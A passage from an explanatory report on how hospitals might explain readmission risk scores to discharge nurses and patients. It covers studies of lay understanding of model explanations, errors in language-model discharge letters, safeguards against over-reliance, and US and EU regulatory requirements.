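The explanation should also turn "30%" into a count, such as "about 30 out of 100 people with records like yours", which shows that the other 70 stay out of hospital. Some of the people with depression interviewed for *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice* preferred "low, medium and high", because listeners "glaze over" at percentages. But a patient told that she is at high risk may assume she will soon be back, even though a 30% risk means she is more than twice as likely to stay out of hospital. A count is accurate only if the model is well calibrated, and the readmission model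 that ranked patients best in Adisa's study was not.

Some feature names sound like accusations, and patients should never see or hear the name "heavy utilizer score" from the diabetes model described earlier. The explanation should still not omit every awkward feature, because patients in *A qualitative Interview Study Investigating Patient, Health Professional, and Developer Perspectives* generally wanted to see all the features, including those they could not change. Participants thought that sensitive features, such as weight or marital status, needed care, and that labels taken straight from the record system might mean nothing to patients.

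### The example patient's version

The nurse's note for the example patient listed her estimated risk, the average risk for all patients, and the points for each of the three reasons. A version for the patient might read as follows.

> You can expect a phone call from your nurse, Anna, on Thursday. She will ask how you are and go through your medicines with you. We offer this call to people who may need hospital care again soon. Out of 100 people with records like yours, about 30 come back to hospital within 30 days and about 70 do not. Nobody can tell which group you will be in. For all our patients, about 12 in 100 come back. We used a computer to make your estimate from three facts. You have been in hospital three times in the past year, which counted most. You also take twelve medicines and live alone. If any of this is wrong, or if you have also stayed at another hospital, please tell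 us. Please keep taking all your medicines as planned. The estimate does not show that any of them is harming you. If one makes you feel unwell, please call us on the number below before you stop or change it.

The text scores at about fifth grade on the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which is based on sentence and word length. It keeps the order of the reasons but drops the points, which the patient doesn't need. The call comes first because it concerns her most, and the number is there to explain why she is getting it. The advice on medicines comes from her care team, and a pharmacist or doctor should approve the wording.

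### How one sentence could stop a medicine

A shorter text might have read, "Your twelve medicines raise your risk of coming back to hospital." This loosely describes the attribution and would pass a check of sign and value. The patient could reasonably conclude that fewer medicines would be safer, but the model never estimated what happens when someone stops a medicine. If she has heart failure, she might first stop taking the water tablet that keeps sending her to the toilet, and fluid could build up in her lungs within days.

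A nurse who misreads the sentence can still catch the mistake by checking with colleagues or the prescription chart, but a patient alone at home has neither check before she takes her tablets. Some patients will already be unsure what to take, since about half of those who take many medicines misinterpret at least one dosage instruction, according to research cited in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension* (Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues, 2026).

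Clinicians can pass the same mistake on to patients. In a small study, *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), clinicians read statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". The clinicians liked these statements, and one commented, "I can tell the patient what to change". But the 15% is how much the model's output changes when someone edits the cholesterol input, not how much lowering a patient's cholesterol would reduce their risk.

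Patients can run into this problem on their own when they use interactive tools. Ngai and colleagues' participants could change the weight entered in the calculator, and some saw the predicted risk rise as they lowered the weight. The tool kept cholesterol and everything else fixed, which produced combinations that may never have appeared in the model's training data. One participant said they would look up whether the effect was real. A discharge tool with a slider for the number of medicines could show the risk falling with each medicine removed, which would look far more believable than a benefit from gaining weight.

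### Felt and tested understanding

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) reports the comparison of SHAP and Occlusion-1 mentioned earlier. The participants were 94 members of the public, standing in for patients, and 69 medical students. All read invented cases of people with symptoms that might indicate stomach or gullet cancer, with a risk calculated by QCancer, a British prediction tool.

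Occlusion-1 hides one feature at a time, here by replacing it with the value of a healthy "baseline patient". One invented patient was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with difficulty swallowing and a predicted risk of 31.9%. According to the text, her age increased this risk by 28.743% relative to an age of 40. This figure is in percentage points, so her predicted risk at 40 would have been about 3%, but a reader could easily take it as a share of the 31.9%. The six listed effects add up to about 108 points, over three times her predicted risk, because the features reinforce one another.

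Each participant saw four cases, two with a SHAP chart and two with Occlusion-1, either as a chart or as text. They rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood the explanation and how much they trusted it. They were then tested on which of four descriptions of a feature's percentage was correct.

| | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding, public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
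| Felt understanding, students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |
| Chose the right description, public | 32% | 24% (both formats) | 24% (both formats) |
| Chose the right description, students | 24% | 39% (both formats) | 39% (both formats) |

The percentages are converted from the published odds and apply to a typical participant. Guessing would give 25%, and only the students' result for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than that. People who rated their understanding above the middle of the scale mostly could not say what the numbers meant. Rago and colleagues concede that the test may have been too hard, though the four descriptions were short and plainly worded.

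When asked to name the most important feature in each case, an easier task, 72% of the public and 86% of the students got at least three out of four right. Readers can find the longest bar without knowing what its length measures, which is a reason to tell a patient which feature counted most and leave out the points.

The claim that format mattered more than content rests mainly on how well the public felt they understood the explanations. Their ratings rose by about one point when text replaced a chart with the same content, but hardly changed when both explanations were charts and only the method differed. The students tended the other way. They rated the Occlusion-1 chart about half a point higher than the SHAP chart, though this could be due to chance, and rated text no higher than charts. Trust ratings were even less consistent. The public trusted the Occlusion-1 text more than the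 SHAP chart, while the students trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more.

Rago and colleagues did not test a text version of SHAP because they saw no obvious way to put it into words that were both faithful and easy to follow. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about the narratives that hospitals might now generate from SHAP. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) partly fills the gap. Lay people felt they understood more when a general text accompanied a SHAP chart, and more still when the text fitted the context. The contextual version made little difference to experts, who preferred brevity. The survey measured only how well people thought they understood.

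The format that the public preferred, Occlusion-1, could also encourage patients to stop taking their medicines. Rago and colleagues call it "actionable" because it lists changes to the model's input that would alter its output, and patients can change how many medicines they take, though not their age. Hiding the example patient's medicine count lowers her score by 8 points, so an explanation in this format would attribute 8 points to her medicines, where SHAP attributes 5.0, and would present them as a comparison with taking fewer.

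Ngai and colleagues got more favourable results. Of nine people with complete scores, six understood the risk display better than they thought they did. But the researchers scored the interviews themselves, and they had recruited friends, relatives and classmates, most with a background in science or technology. An 81-year-old may do worse on the day she leaves hospital.

### Discharge texts written by language models

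Far more research exists on language models that rewrite discharge documents for patients than on explaining risk scores to them. The rewritten documents summarise a record rather than explain a risk model, so this research is only indirectly relevant. It does show how well language models write for patients and how often they leave out facts.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language* (Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which GPT-4 rewrote 50 discharge summaries. The average reading level fell from eleventh to sixth grade, and an understandability score rose from 13% to 81%, according to NYU Langone Health's *AI Model Makes Hospital Notes Patient-Friendly* (2024). Doctors judged the rewritten text entirely complete in 56 of 100 reviews and raised safety concerns in 18.

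Later work has not always matched that reading level. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, GPT-4o lowered the reading level of heart patients' summaries from college only to tenth grade. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a review of 31 studies, found that language models improve readability but do not consistently bring it down to a sixth-grade level.

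Readability formulas can also miss what helps a reader. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026) gave 341 adults recruited online either an invented Italian discharge letter or GPT-4's unedited rewrite of it. The rewrite scored no better on an Italian readability index, but its readers had a median comprehension score of 4 out of 5, compared with 2 for readers of the original. A parallel study of 791 medical and nursing students found a smaller gain. In neither study did the rewrite help people find the date of the follow-up appointment, one of the few things a patient has to act on. The researchers assigned the letters by whether a person's age was odd or even, and about a quarter of the online group dropped out before the comprehension questions.

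Holderried and colleagues had 48 trained patient actors read both a standard letter and GPT-4's version and write down what a patient would need to know. They fully stated 45.7% of the key facts with GPT-4's letter and 38.5% with the standard one. The gain was largest for medicines, from 50.8% to 66.9%. They still missed about a quarter of the facts altogether. GPT-4 had also dropped 5 of the 72 facts that doctors considered essential, and the researchers left those five out of the scoring for both letters. If the five counted as missed with GPT-4's letter, and the actors had stated them as often as the other facts with the standard one, the lead for GPT-4's letter would shrink from 7 points to about 4.

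*A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT-4–Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 553 adults on four discharge notes each, two of them translated into plain language by GPT-4. Translation raised scores on a four-question test by 1.2 points, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries*, and the benefit was larger for people with less health knowledge. But 1,039 people had enrolled, and those who dropped out were disproportionately Black or without a bachelor's degree, so the readers who most need plain language were the most likely to be missing from the results.

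Omissions are the most worrying errors. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* describes a patient whose doctor had stopped atenolol and one other drug and started others, including the blood thinner warfarin. One model's discharge instructions left out every medication change. A better-instructed model mentioned metoprolol, the replacement for atenolol, but didn't tell the patient to stop atenolol. Both drugs slow the heart, and a patient who followed those instructions might take them together.

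Language models also add things. *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, a review of seven studies of clinic letters, found recurring cases of invented or tactless additions, and none of the studies had evaluated whether these could harm patients. Most of this research used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which newer models have replaced. In a Stanford pilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote summaries for doctors rather than patients. Doctors checked 100 of them and found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented content in 2%, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*.

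A doctor can spot an odd sentence by reading the text, but has to compare it with the record to notice a missing one. The most important sentence in the example patient's letter is the one telling her to keep taking her medicines. Software should insert that sentence as fixed wording so that a language model can't omit it.

### Whether the patient should see the score

Telling the patient about her score lets her check the facts behind it. She can report missing admissions, or explain that her sister now stays with her. If she asks why the hospital keeps ringing her, an honest answer has to mention the estimate. Some patients want time with the information before they talk to anyone. One patient interviewed for *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* wanted to see results in the online portal first, because "you don't really have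 time to contemplate things" at the doctor's office. Another thought patients should come in and have someone explain the chart.

Fear that patients will object to a computer's involvement seems a weak reason to hide it. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* found that telling patients AI had helped write a message did not greatly reduce their satisfaction, and that they preferred the shortest disclosure. However, a message about a prescription is less personal than a forecast of one's own health.

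Showing patients a risk score can worry them without giving them anything to do about it. Kidney patients in the focus groups for *How to optimize the design and implementation of risk prediction tools* warned that some people could be "overcome with anxiety", and said doctors should first ask whether a patient wants to know. They found a number of little use on its own. Patients interviewed for *The Significance of a Cerebrovascular Accident Outcome Prediction Model*, a study of forecasts after stroke, disagreed about whether they wanted predictions at all. One disliked percentages because nobody could tell him what 90% meant for him. Most of the staff worried about adding to the information patients already get, though some caregivers thought a prediction could be useful in the discharge conversation.

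A label such as "high risk of readmission" can also stigmatise the patient. It can stay in her record and affect how staff on the next ward treat her. She may also hear it as criticism for using too much care or for living alone.

How much to tell a patient about her score depends largely on whether the hospital will act on it. *Breaking bad news in the era of artificial intelligence and algorithmic medicine* argues that the duty to tell a patient grows when the predicted condition is serious and can be prevented or treated, and that a model built on many people's data leaves considerable uncertainty about any one person. Readmission is only partly preventable, and the score does not show which readmissions could be prevented. If the hospital uses the score to offer a call or a home visit, it can explain the offer and the facts behind it, and give the number to patients who say they want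 it. If it offers nothing, telling a patient that her risk is "30 out of 100" mostly gives her a reason to worry. In either case, a nurse should be there to answer questions, so the score should not appear in a patient portal when no nurse is available. This compromise is based on interviews about other illnesses, in which patients disagreed.

### No trial with patients leaving hospital

No published trial appears to have given patients leaving hospital an attribution-based explanation of their own risk score and measured what they did next. In *Risky business*, Walsh, McKillop and colleagues (2021) looked for research on how to communicate the results of predictive models to patients and found only ten studies that qualified. Five years later, Ngai and colleagues found that research on explanations still concentrated on clinicians.

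The closest trial tested plain-language discharge summaries, not explanations of risk scores. In *Effects of large language model-generated, patient-oriented discharge summaries on patient activation*, Rust, Frings and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 128 inpatients of a German hospital to a standard discharge summary or a plain-language version written by GPT-4o and reviewed by the treating doctor. On a questionnaire at discharge, patients who received the plain-language version rated their knowledge, skills and confidence in looking after themselves 9.6 points higher than those who received the standard one. Recruitment took about a month, which shows that such research is feasible on a working ward. The abstract reports nothing about medicines taken at home or returns to hospital.

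More trials of this kind are under way or finished. *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Create Patient-Friendly Discharge Summaries* is NYU Langone Health's registry entry for a completed trial. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) sets out plans for two more. All of them test translations of medical documents.

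A trial of risk explanations could give every patient the same follow-up plan, add a count such as "10 in 100" for one group, and add the count with its reasons for another. The nurse who phones two or three days later could ask which medicines the patient has taken since coming home and whether she has stopped any. The trial would also need to examine patients whose scores are too low, because lay people in the mole experiment followed wrong advice more often when it came with a text. A patient who reads that only 10 in 100 people like her return to hospital, and sees sensible reasons for that number, may decide that her follow-up appointment can wait.

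## Safeguards against over-trust, and what the rules require

Plausible reasons for a wrong score can discourage nurses and patients from checking it. A hospital can counter this by changing when nurses see the score and how they learn to use it, making the reasons easier to check, and stating in the note what the model does not take into account. Most of the evidence for these safeguards comes from other tasks, and each safeguard takes time or reduces the benefit of correct advice.

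### Deciding before seeing the score

In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they can accept an answer. For instance, a program can make users wait for the AI's explanation or ask them to commit to their own answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports that these functions made people follow AI advice less often, both when it was wrong and when it was correct. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

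Suppose a model gives correct advice about 80 patients in 100. If a forced pause leads nurses to reject wrong advice about four more patients and correct advice about another four, the number of good decisions stays the same. The pause is then worthwhile only if the mistakes it prevents are more harmful than the ones it causes.

In the skin experiments described earlier, whether participants saw the advice before or after making their own decision also made little difference to final accuracy. Deciding first may therefore keep a nurse's judgement independent without making her decisions more accurate.

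Before the screen shows the risk score, the nurse could record whether she would arrange a follow-up call. The hospital would then also have a record of what nurses would have decided without the model, which most ward studies lack. At half a minute per patient, recording these answers for eight discharges would take four minutes. But the record is useful only if nurses answer honestly. In the readiness study by Weiss and colleagues, nurses' ratings rose when a low rating meant extra paperwork, so the answer should take one tap and create no further duties.

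A more radical proposal is for decision-support tools to stop leading with a conclusion. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, argue that most of these tools give doctors "ready-made conclusions" that compete with their own judgement. They point out that a patient who is recovering and one who is getting worse can have identical data at a given moment, and so receive the same prediction. A nurse who has seen both patients for three days can tell which is which. The article is an opinion piece, and its proposal still needs testing.

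### When checking costs more than it gains

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance on AI is often a choice about effort, though many researchers have blamed fixed habits of mind, such as sticking to the first answer one sees. Accepting the AI's advice takes almost no effort but sometimes leads to a mistake, which people can make less likely by checking the advice or doing the task alone. They weigh the extra effort against the benefit, often without noticing, and accept the advice when checking doesn't seem worth the effort.

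On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes the AI's answer much easier to check. In earlier experiments, explanations often saved little effort. In one task, participants answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage itself.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument with online workers in the United States, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

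| What the researchers varied | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze | 340 | A highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes but reduced over-reliance in the largest |
| Route highlighted in the maze or written beside it ("left, up, right") | 340, half of them from the first experiment | Over-reliance was higher with the written route in medium and large mazes |
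| Change of colour where the route crossed a wall | 15 with this version | Nobody accepted a wrong suggestion |
| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | 114 | Over-reliance was lower with the larger bonus |

The written route was no better than no explanation. This suggests that an explanation helps when the reader can match it to the evidence with little effort. It does not show that every written explanation fails, because a long list of directions is much harder to follow than "admitted three times in the past year". Nobody over-relied with the colour change, but with only 15 people the true rate could easily be above zero.

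Following a highlighted route to a maze's exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right, but the reasons for a risk score don't prove the score, even if they are all true. In the mazes, the AI's mistakes were also always visible in the explanation, whereas a faithful note for the patient with missing admissions contains no visible mistake.

### What a nurse can check in a minute

Suppose a nurse discharges eight patients per shift, one risk score in 20 is wrong because of a faulty input, and a check finds half of these errors. If each check takes five minutes, she spends 40 minutes per shift checking and finds one error every five shifts. If each check takes one minute, she finds as many errors in eight minutes. Few nurses could keep up the longer check, and it would be unfair to call them careless for stopping.

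Even when a score is easy to check, nurses have less reason to check it if finding an error means more work. Many nurses in the Black Book survey reported having to write a justification when they override a score. A hospital that wants nurses to check scores should therefore make it easy to act on what they find.

The next table applies this to the example patient with an estimated risk of 30%. It assumes the nurse has the record open and the patient can answer questions.

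| Statement | How to check it | Possible in a minute? |
|---|---|---|
| She was admitted three times in the past year | Open the list of stays | Yes, for this hospital |
| She has not stayed at another hospital | Ask her or her family | Usually |
| She takes twelve medicines | Count them on the medication list | Yes, but not whether she takes them all |
| She lives alone | Ask her | Yes |
| Her admissions add 10.5 percentage points | Recompute the attributions | No |
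| Her risk is 30% | Compare predictions with outcomes for many similar patients | No |

A nurse can check the model's inputs, but not how the model combined them or whether its percentages are accurate. After confirming three inputs, she may feel that she has confirmed the 30% estimate as well. The hospital has to test the model's percentages on its own patients and give her the results.

The nurse should spend her minute on the question most likely to change her decision. If she will phone the patient anyway, it hardly matters whether the list has eleven medicines or twelve. But if she is about to skip the call because of a low score, asking about other hospitals could change that.

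### Links to the chart

Linking each reason to the entry behind it makes the reason easier to check. The support for this is an analogy with the mazes, where people caught more errors when the software drew the route on the maze than when it wrote the route beside it.

Links could also limit invented statements. If a program, rather than the language model, attaches the links, it can block any sentence about the patient that has no entry to link to. This would have blocked the invented dizziness in the earlier faulty note. A sentence could still link to a real entry and misstate it, so the hospital would still need to compare the text with the data.

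Links can lead only to what the record contains, which is their greatest weakness. A statement such as "No admissions in the past year" has no entry to link to. For such statements, the note should name the hospitals whose records the model searched, so the nurse knows what to ask.

An explanation that doesn't link back to the evidence may draw attention away from it. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 16 hospital staff (12 ward managers or their assistants and four registered nurses). The staff judged six AI suggestions for changing a shift schedule, with and without a short reason such as "reduction of overstaffing".

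When suggestions came with reasons, the median share of viewing time that staff spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share on the schedule fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Staff accepted about the same number of suggestions with reasons (4.5) as without (4.4). Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reduced the need to check the schedule, but the staff may also have checked it less than they should have. The experiment did not compare good suggestions with bad ones, so it cannot show which explanation is correct.

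### Stating uncertainty

Rollwagen and colleagues also tested whether staff understood uncertainty in forecasts of staffing needs. A line showed the most likely value, and a shaded band around it showed the range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Staff could use an information button to learn that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

Participants were good at naming the days when they needed to change the schedule, scoring at least 0.94 on a scale where 1 means no wrong or missing days. They scored 0.31 at naming the days with the least certain forecast of absences. Adding a chart of past forecasts and actual values raised this to 0.50, but on a similar question about care demand the score fell from 0.38 to 0.28. With 16 people, neither change was statistically reliable.

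The band also lowered people's confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7. Lower confidence helps if people become less sure of their wrong answers in particular, but confidence had no clear relation to performance. Showing nurses the band could therefore make them hesitate without helping them see which scores to doubt.

Rollwagen and colleagues cite two more encouraging studies. In a skin-cancer experiment by Cao and colleagues, expressing the AI's uncertainty as a frequency helped people adjust how much they relied on the AI. Interviews by Prabhudesai and colleagues with 17 lay people suggest that seeing uncertainty made people think more carefully and rely less on the system. The way uncertainty is expressed seems to matter, and a count such as "30 in 100" has more support than a shaded band.

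A range around a risk score also leaves out some of the most important uncertainty, such as missing records. If the model's 10% came from 1,000 similar patients, sampling error alone would give a range of about 8% to 12%. For the patient with two missing admissions, that narrow range would make the wrong score look more trustworthy. The nurse would learn more from the sentence "We have records from this hospital only."

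### Training

Training can teach nurses what a score means and let them practise spotting mistakes. Explaining the meaning has some value, as interviews by Haas and colleagues showed for SHAP charts. But the staff who misread the uncertainty bands also had an explanation available, so a sentence of instruction may not be enough.

General clinical experience is not a substitute for safeguards against over-trust. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) cites a mammogram study in which wrong AI suggestions misled radiologists at every level of experience. Nurses also see too few similar patients to learn from outcomes on the ward.

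Practice cases can give nurses the feedback they don't get on the ward. Participants in the maze experiments first practiced alone and then with the AI, which made some mistakes. After each attempt, they learned whether they were right. The researchers added this stage because people in pilot tests behaved erratically until they knew the system. Everyone received the practice, so the experiments don't show how much it reduced over-reliance.

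A trainer could give discharge nurses the cases proposed earlier for an experiment, which have admissions deleted from the record. Each nurse would decide whether the patient should get a follow-up call and then see the full record. The set should include plenty of correct scores, or nurses will learn to distrust the model in general. An hour of this training for 150 nurses takes 150 hours of nursing time, and the hospital would have to repeat it for new staff and perhaps after major changes to the model.

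### What a careful note would contain

The following version for the example patient puts these safeguards together. The estimate appears only after the nurse has answered the opening question.

> Would you arrange a follow-up call for this patient? Yes / No / Unsure\
> The model used her three admissions in the past year (open list of stays), her twelve medicines (open medication list) and the fact that she lives alone (open nursing assessment).\
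> We searched only this hospital's records. Could you ask whether she has stayed at another hospital in the past year?\
> We estimate that about 30 in 100 patients with records like hers return within 30 days, compared with 12 in 100 of all our patients. Her admissions counted most toward this estimate.\
> The model does not include why she was admitted, how she manages her medicines or who visits her. The estimate does not predict what a change in her care would achieve.

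This note omits the percentage points that the earlier version gave for each reason. A hospital can keep those figures behind a link for anyone who wants to inspect the model. Some of these choices have stronger support than others.

| Choice | What supports it | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse answers before seeing the estimate | Forcing functions reduced reliance on wrong advice, and on right advice too | Experiments on other tasks |
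| Each fact has a link | Highlighted routes worked better than written ones | Analogy with mazes |
| A count and no range | Frequencies helped in skin-cancer screening, and hospital staff misread shaded bands | Experiments on other tasks |
| No points for each reason | Most lay readers in the study by Rago and colleagues could not say what such numbers meant | Experiment with lay people and students |
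| No causal claims | Attributions do not estimate the effect of a change in care | Mathematics |
| Records searched, with a question to ask | A missing admission leaves no trace in the record | Judgement alone |
| A list of facts in place of a flowing paragraph | Short items are easier to check one by one | Judgement alone |
| A fixed statement of what the model lacks | It may remind the nurse to use what she knows | Judgement alone |

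The note also leaves out treatment advice, reassuring phrases and any reason the model did not use. Nurses may stop reading the fixed statements after a few weeks, so the question about other hospitals should be prominent when the answer could change the plan, especially when the score is low.

### The FDA and independent review

In the United States, software that supports clinical decisions can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some of this software. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption.

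To be exempt, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information about a patient or other medical information, such as guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing her judgement. It must also let her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

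Registered nurses, licensed practical nurses and clinical social workers all count as health professionals, so the exemption can cover a tool for discharge nurses. The exemption does not cover software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers. The FDA treats that software as a device, though it chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk products. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the new guidance still deals only with tools for professionals.

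An explanation's legal status could therefore depend on who receives it. Software that helps a professional assemble discharge papers can be exempt, but a chatbot that explains a readmission score to the patient and recommends what to do next would probably count as a device.

To allow independent review, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language which inputs the software needs, how they built and tested it, and on which patients. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and identify missing or unexpected data. The FDA also advises putting the most useful information first to avoid overload, which supports a short note with links to more detail.

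The FDA says automation bias can lead professionals to follow wrong advice or fail to act because no advice appeared. Because urgency makes this worse, the FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not allow independent review. Covington notes that the agency has not explained what counts as "time-critical". Planning home care is rarely an emergency, but a nurse with several patients leaving before noon may have as little time to check the software's advice.

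It is also unclear whether the FDA would enforce device requirements for a 30-day readmission score. The FDA classes software as a device if it uses daily readings, such as heart rate, to predict hospitalisation for heart failure. But it does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that estimates complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, if a professional reviews the output. A readmission score resembles the heart-failure tool in what it predicts and the transplant tool in how staff use it.

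### US certification rules for health records

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) oversees another set of US rules, which covers certified electronic record systems. Hospitals need these systems for some Medicare programmes. ONC's 2024 rule, HTI-1, applies to tools that learn relationships from training data and produce predictions, including readmission models. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that developers do not have to offer such tools, but those who do must give users enough information to judge whether a tool is fair, valid, effective and safe.

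The rule calls this information "source attributes". According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), they include the tool's intended use, uses outside its scope, the training and test data, and whether the tool uses demographic or social data. Users must be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. These attributes describe the tool in general, so the rule never required a reason for an individual patient's score.

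ONC has decided to drop these requirements in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule known as HTI-5 and published on 28 October 2026. The rule removes all source-attribute requirements and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The older requirements remain formally in force until the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, with some parts following on 1 January 2027.

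Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change. A description behind a link may do little for a nurse with eight discharges, but it can help whoever buys or audits the software, who has more time and can ask whether the training data resemble the hospital's patients.

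Hospitals can still use their contracts to require developers to provide the information. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) advises developers to check their remaining duties under customer contracts, FDA requirements and anti-discrimination law. A developer who wants the FDA exemption also has good reason to keep publishing much of the same material.

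### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest duties for high-risk systems, which Ankolekar expects to include many medical AI tools. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and a nurse who fears punishment for overriding a score has little of that authority.

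Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them and is based on a system listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III includes tools that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. Medical devices fall under a different annex, so a readmission model might require human oversight as a medical device without giving the patient a right to an explanation, unless a public body also used it to decide who receives home care. Ankolekar reads Article 86 more broadly than its wording, as a legal basis for patients to ask about AI-driven medical recommendations in general.

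These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk classification, so patients can probably make little use of it before the end of 2027.

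Patients may also turn to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which offers safeguards against decisions based "solely on automated processing", including information about the logic involved. Ankolekar points out the paradox that a nurse's involvement may weaken the patient's claim to an explanation, because a decision she makes is no longer fully automated. If she simply follows the score, the patient loses that protection and gets no independent judgement in return.

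### Does a fluent narrative allow independent review?

One of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, is close to the problem. The developer names the intended users and outlines the training data, but the FDA still regards the software as a device because professionals cannot independently review the basis for its recommendations. They don't know exactly which inputs it used, whether the test data resemble their own patients, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

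A narrative can name the inputs and the key variables, but it usually omits the test data and how often patients with an estimate of 30% return. Even a faithful narrative therefore gives a nurse only part of what the FDA's criteria call for. A narrative that a language model wrote without seeing the attributions may not even name the right variables.

The patient with the missing admissions poses a harder problem. Her note could list every input, correctly name the lack of recent admissions as the main reason for her low score, and link to a full description of the model. The FDA recommends pointing out missing data, but the software cannot detect the gap because the admissions count is zero rather than blank. The nurse can review the score independently only if she gets information elsewhere, such as from the patient. The note can support that review by prompting her to ask, but it hinders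 the review if smooth prose makes the matter seem settled.

Nobody can tell by reading a note whether it helps nurses review the score. The FDA says developers may need usability testing in some cases. The experiment with deleted admissions could serve as such a test if nurses took part under the time pressure of an ordinary shift. If they accept more wrong scores with the note than without it, the note does not help them review the score, even if it contains every item on the FDA's list.
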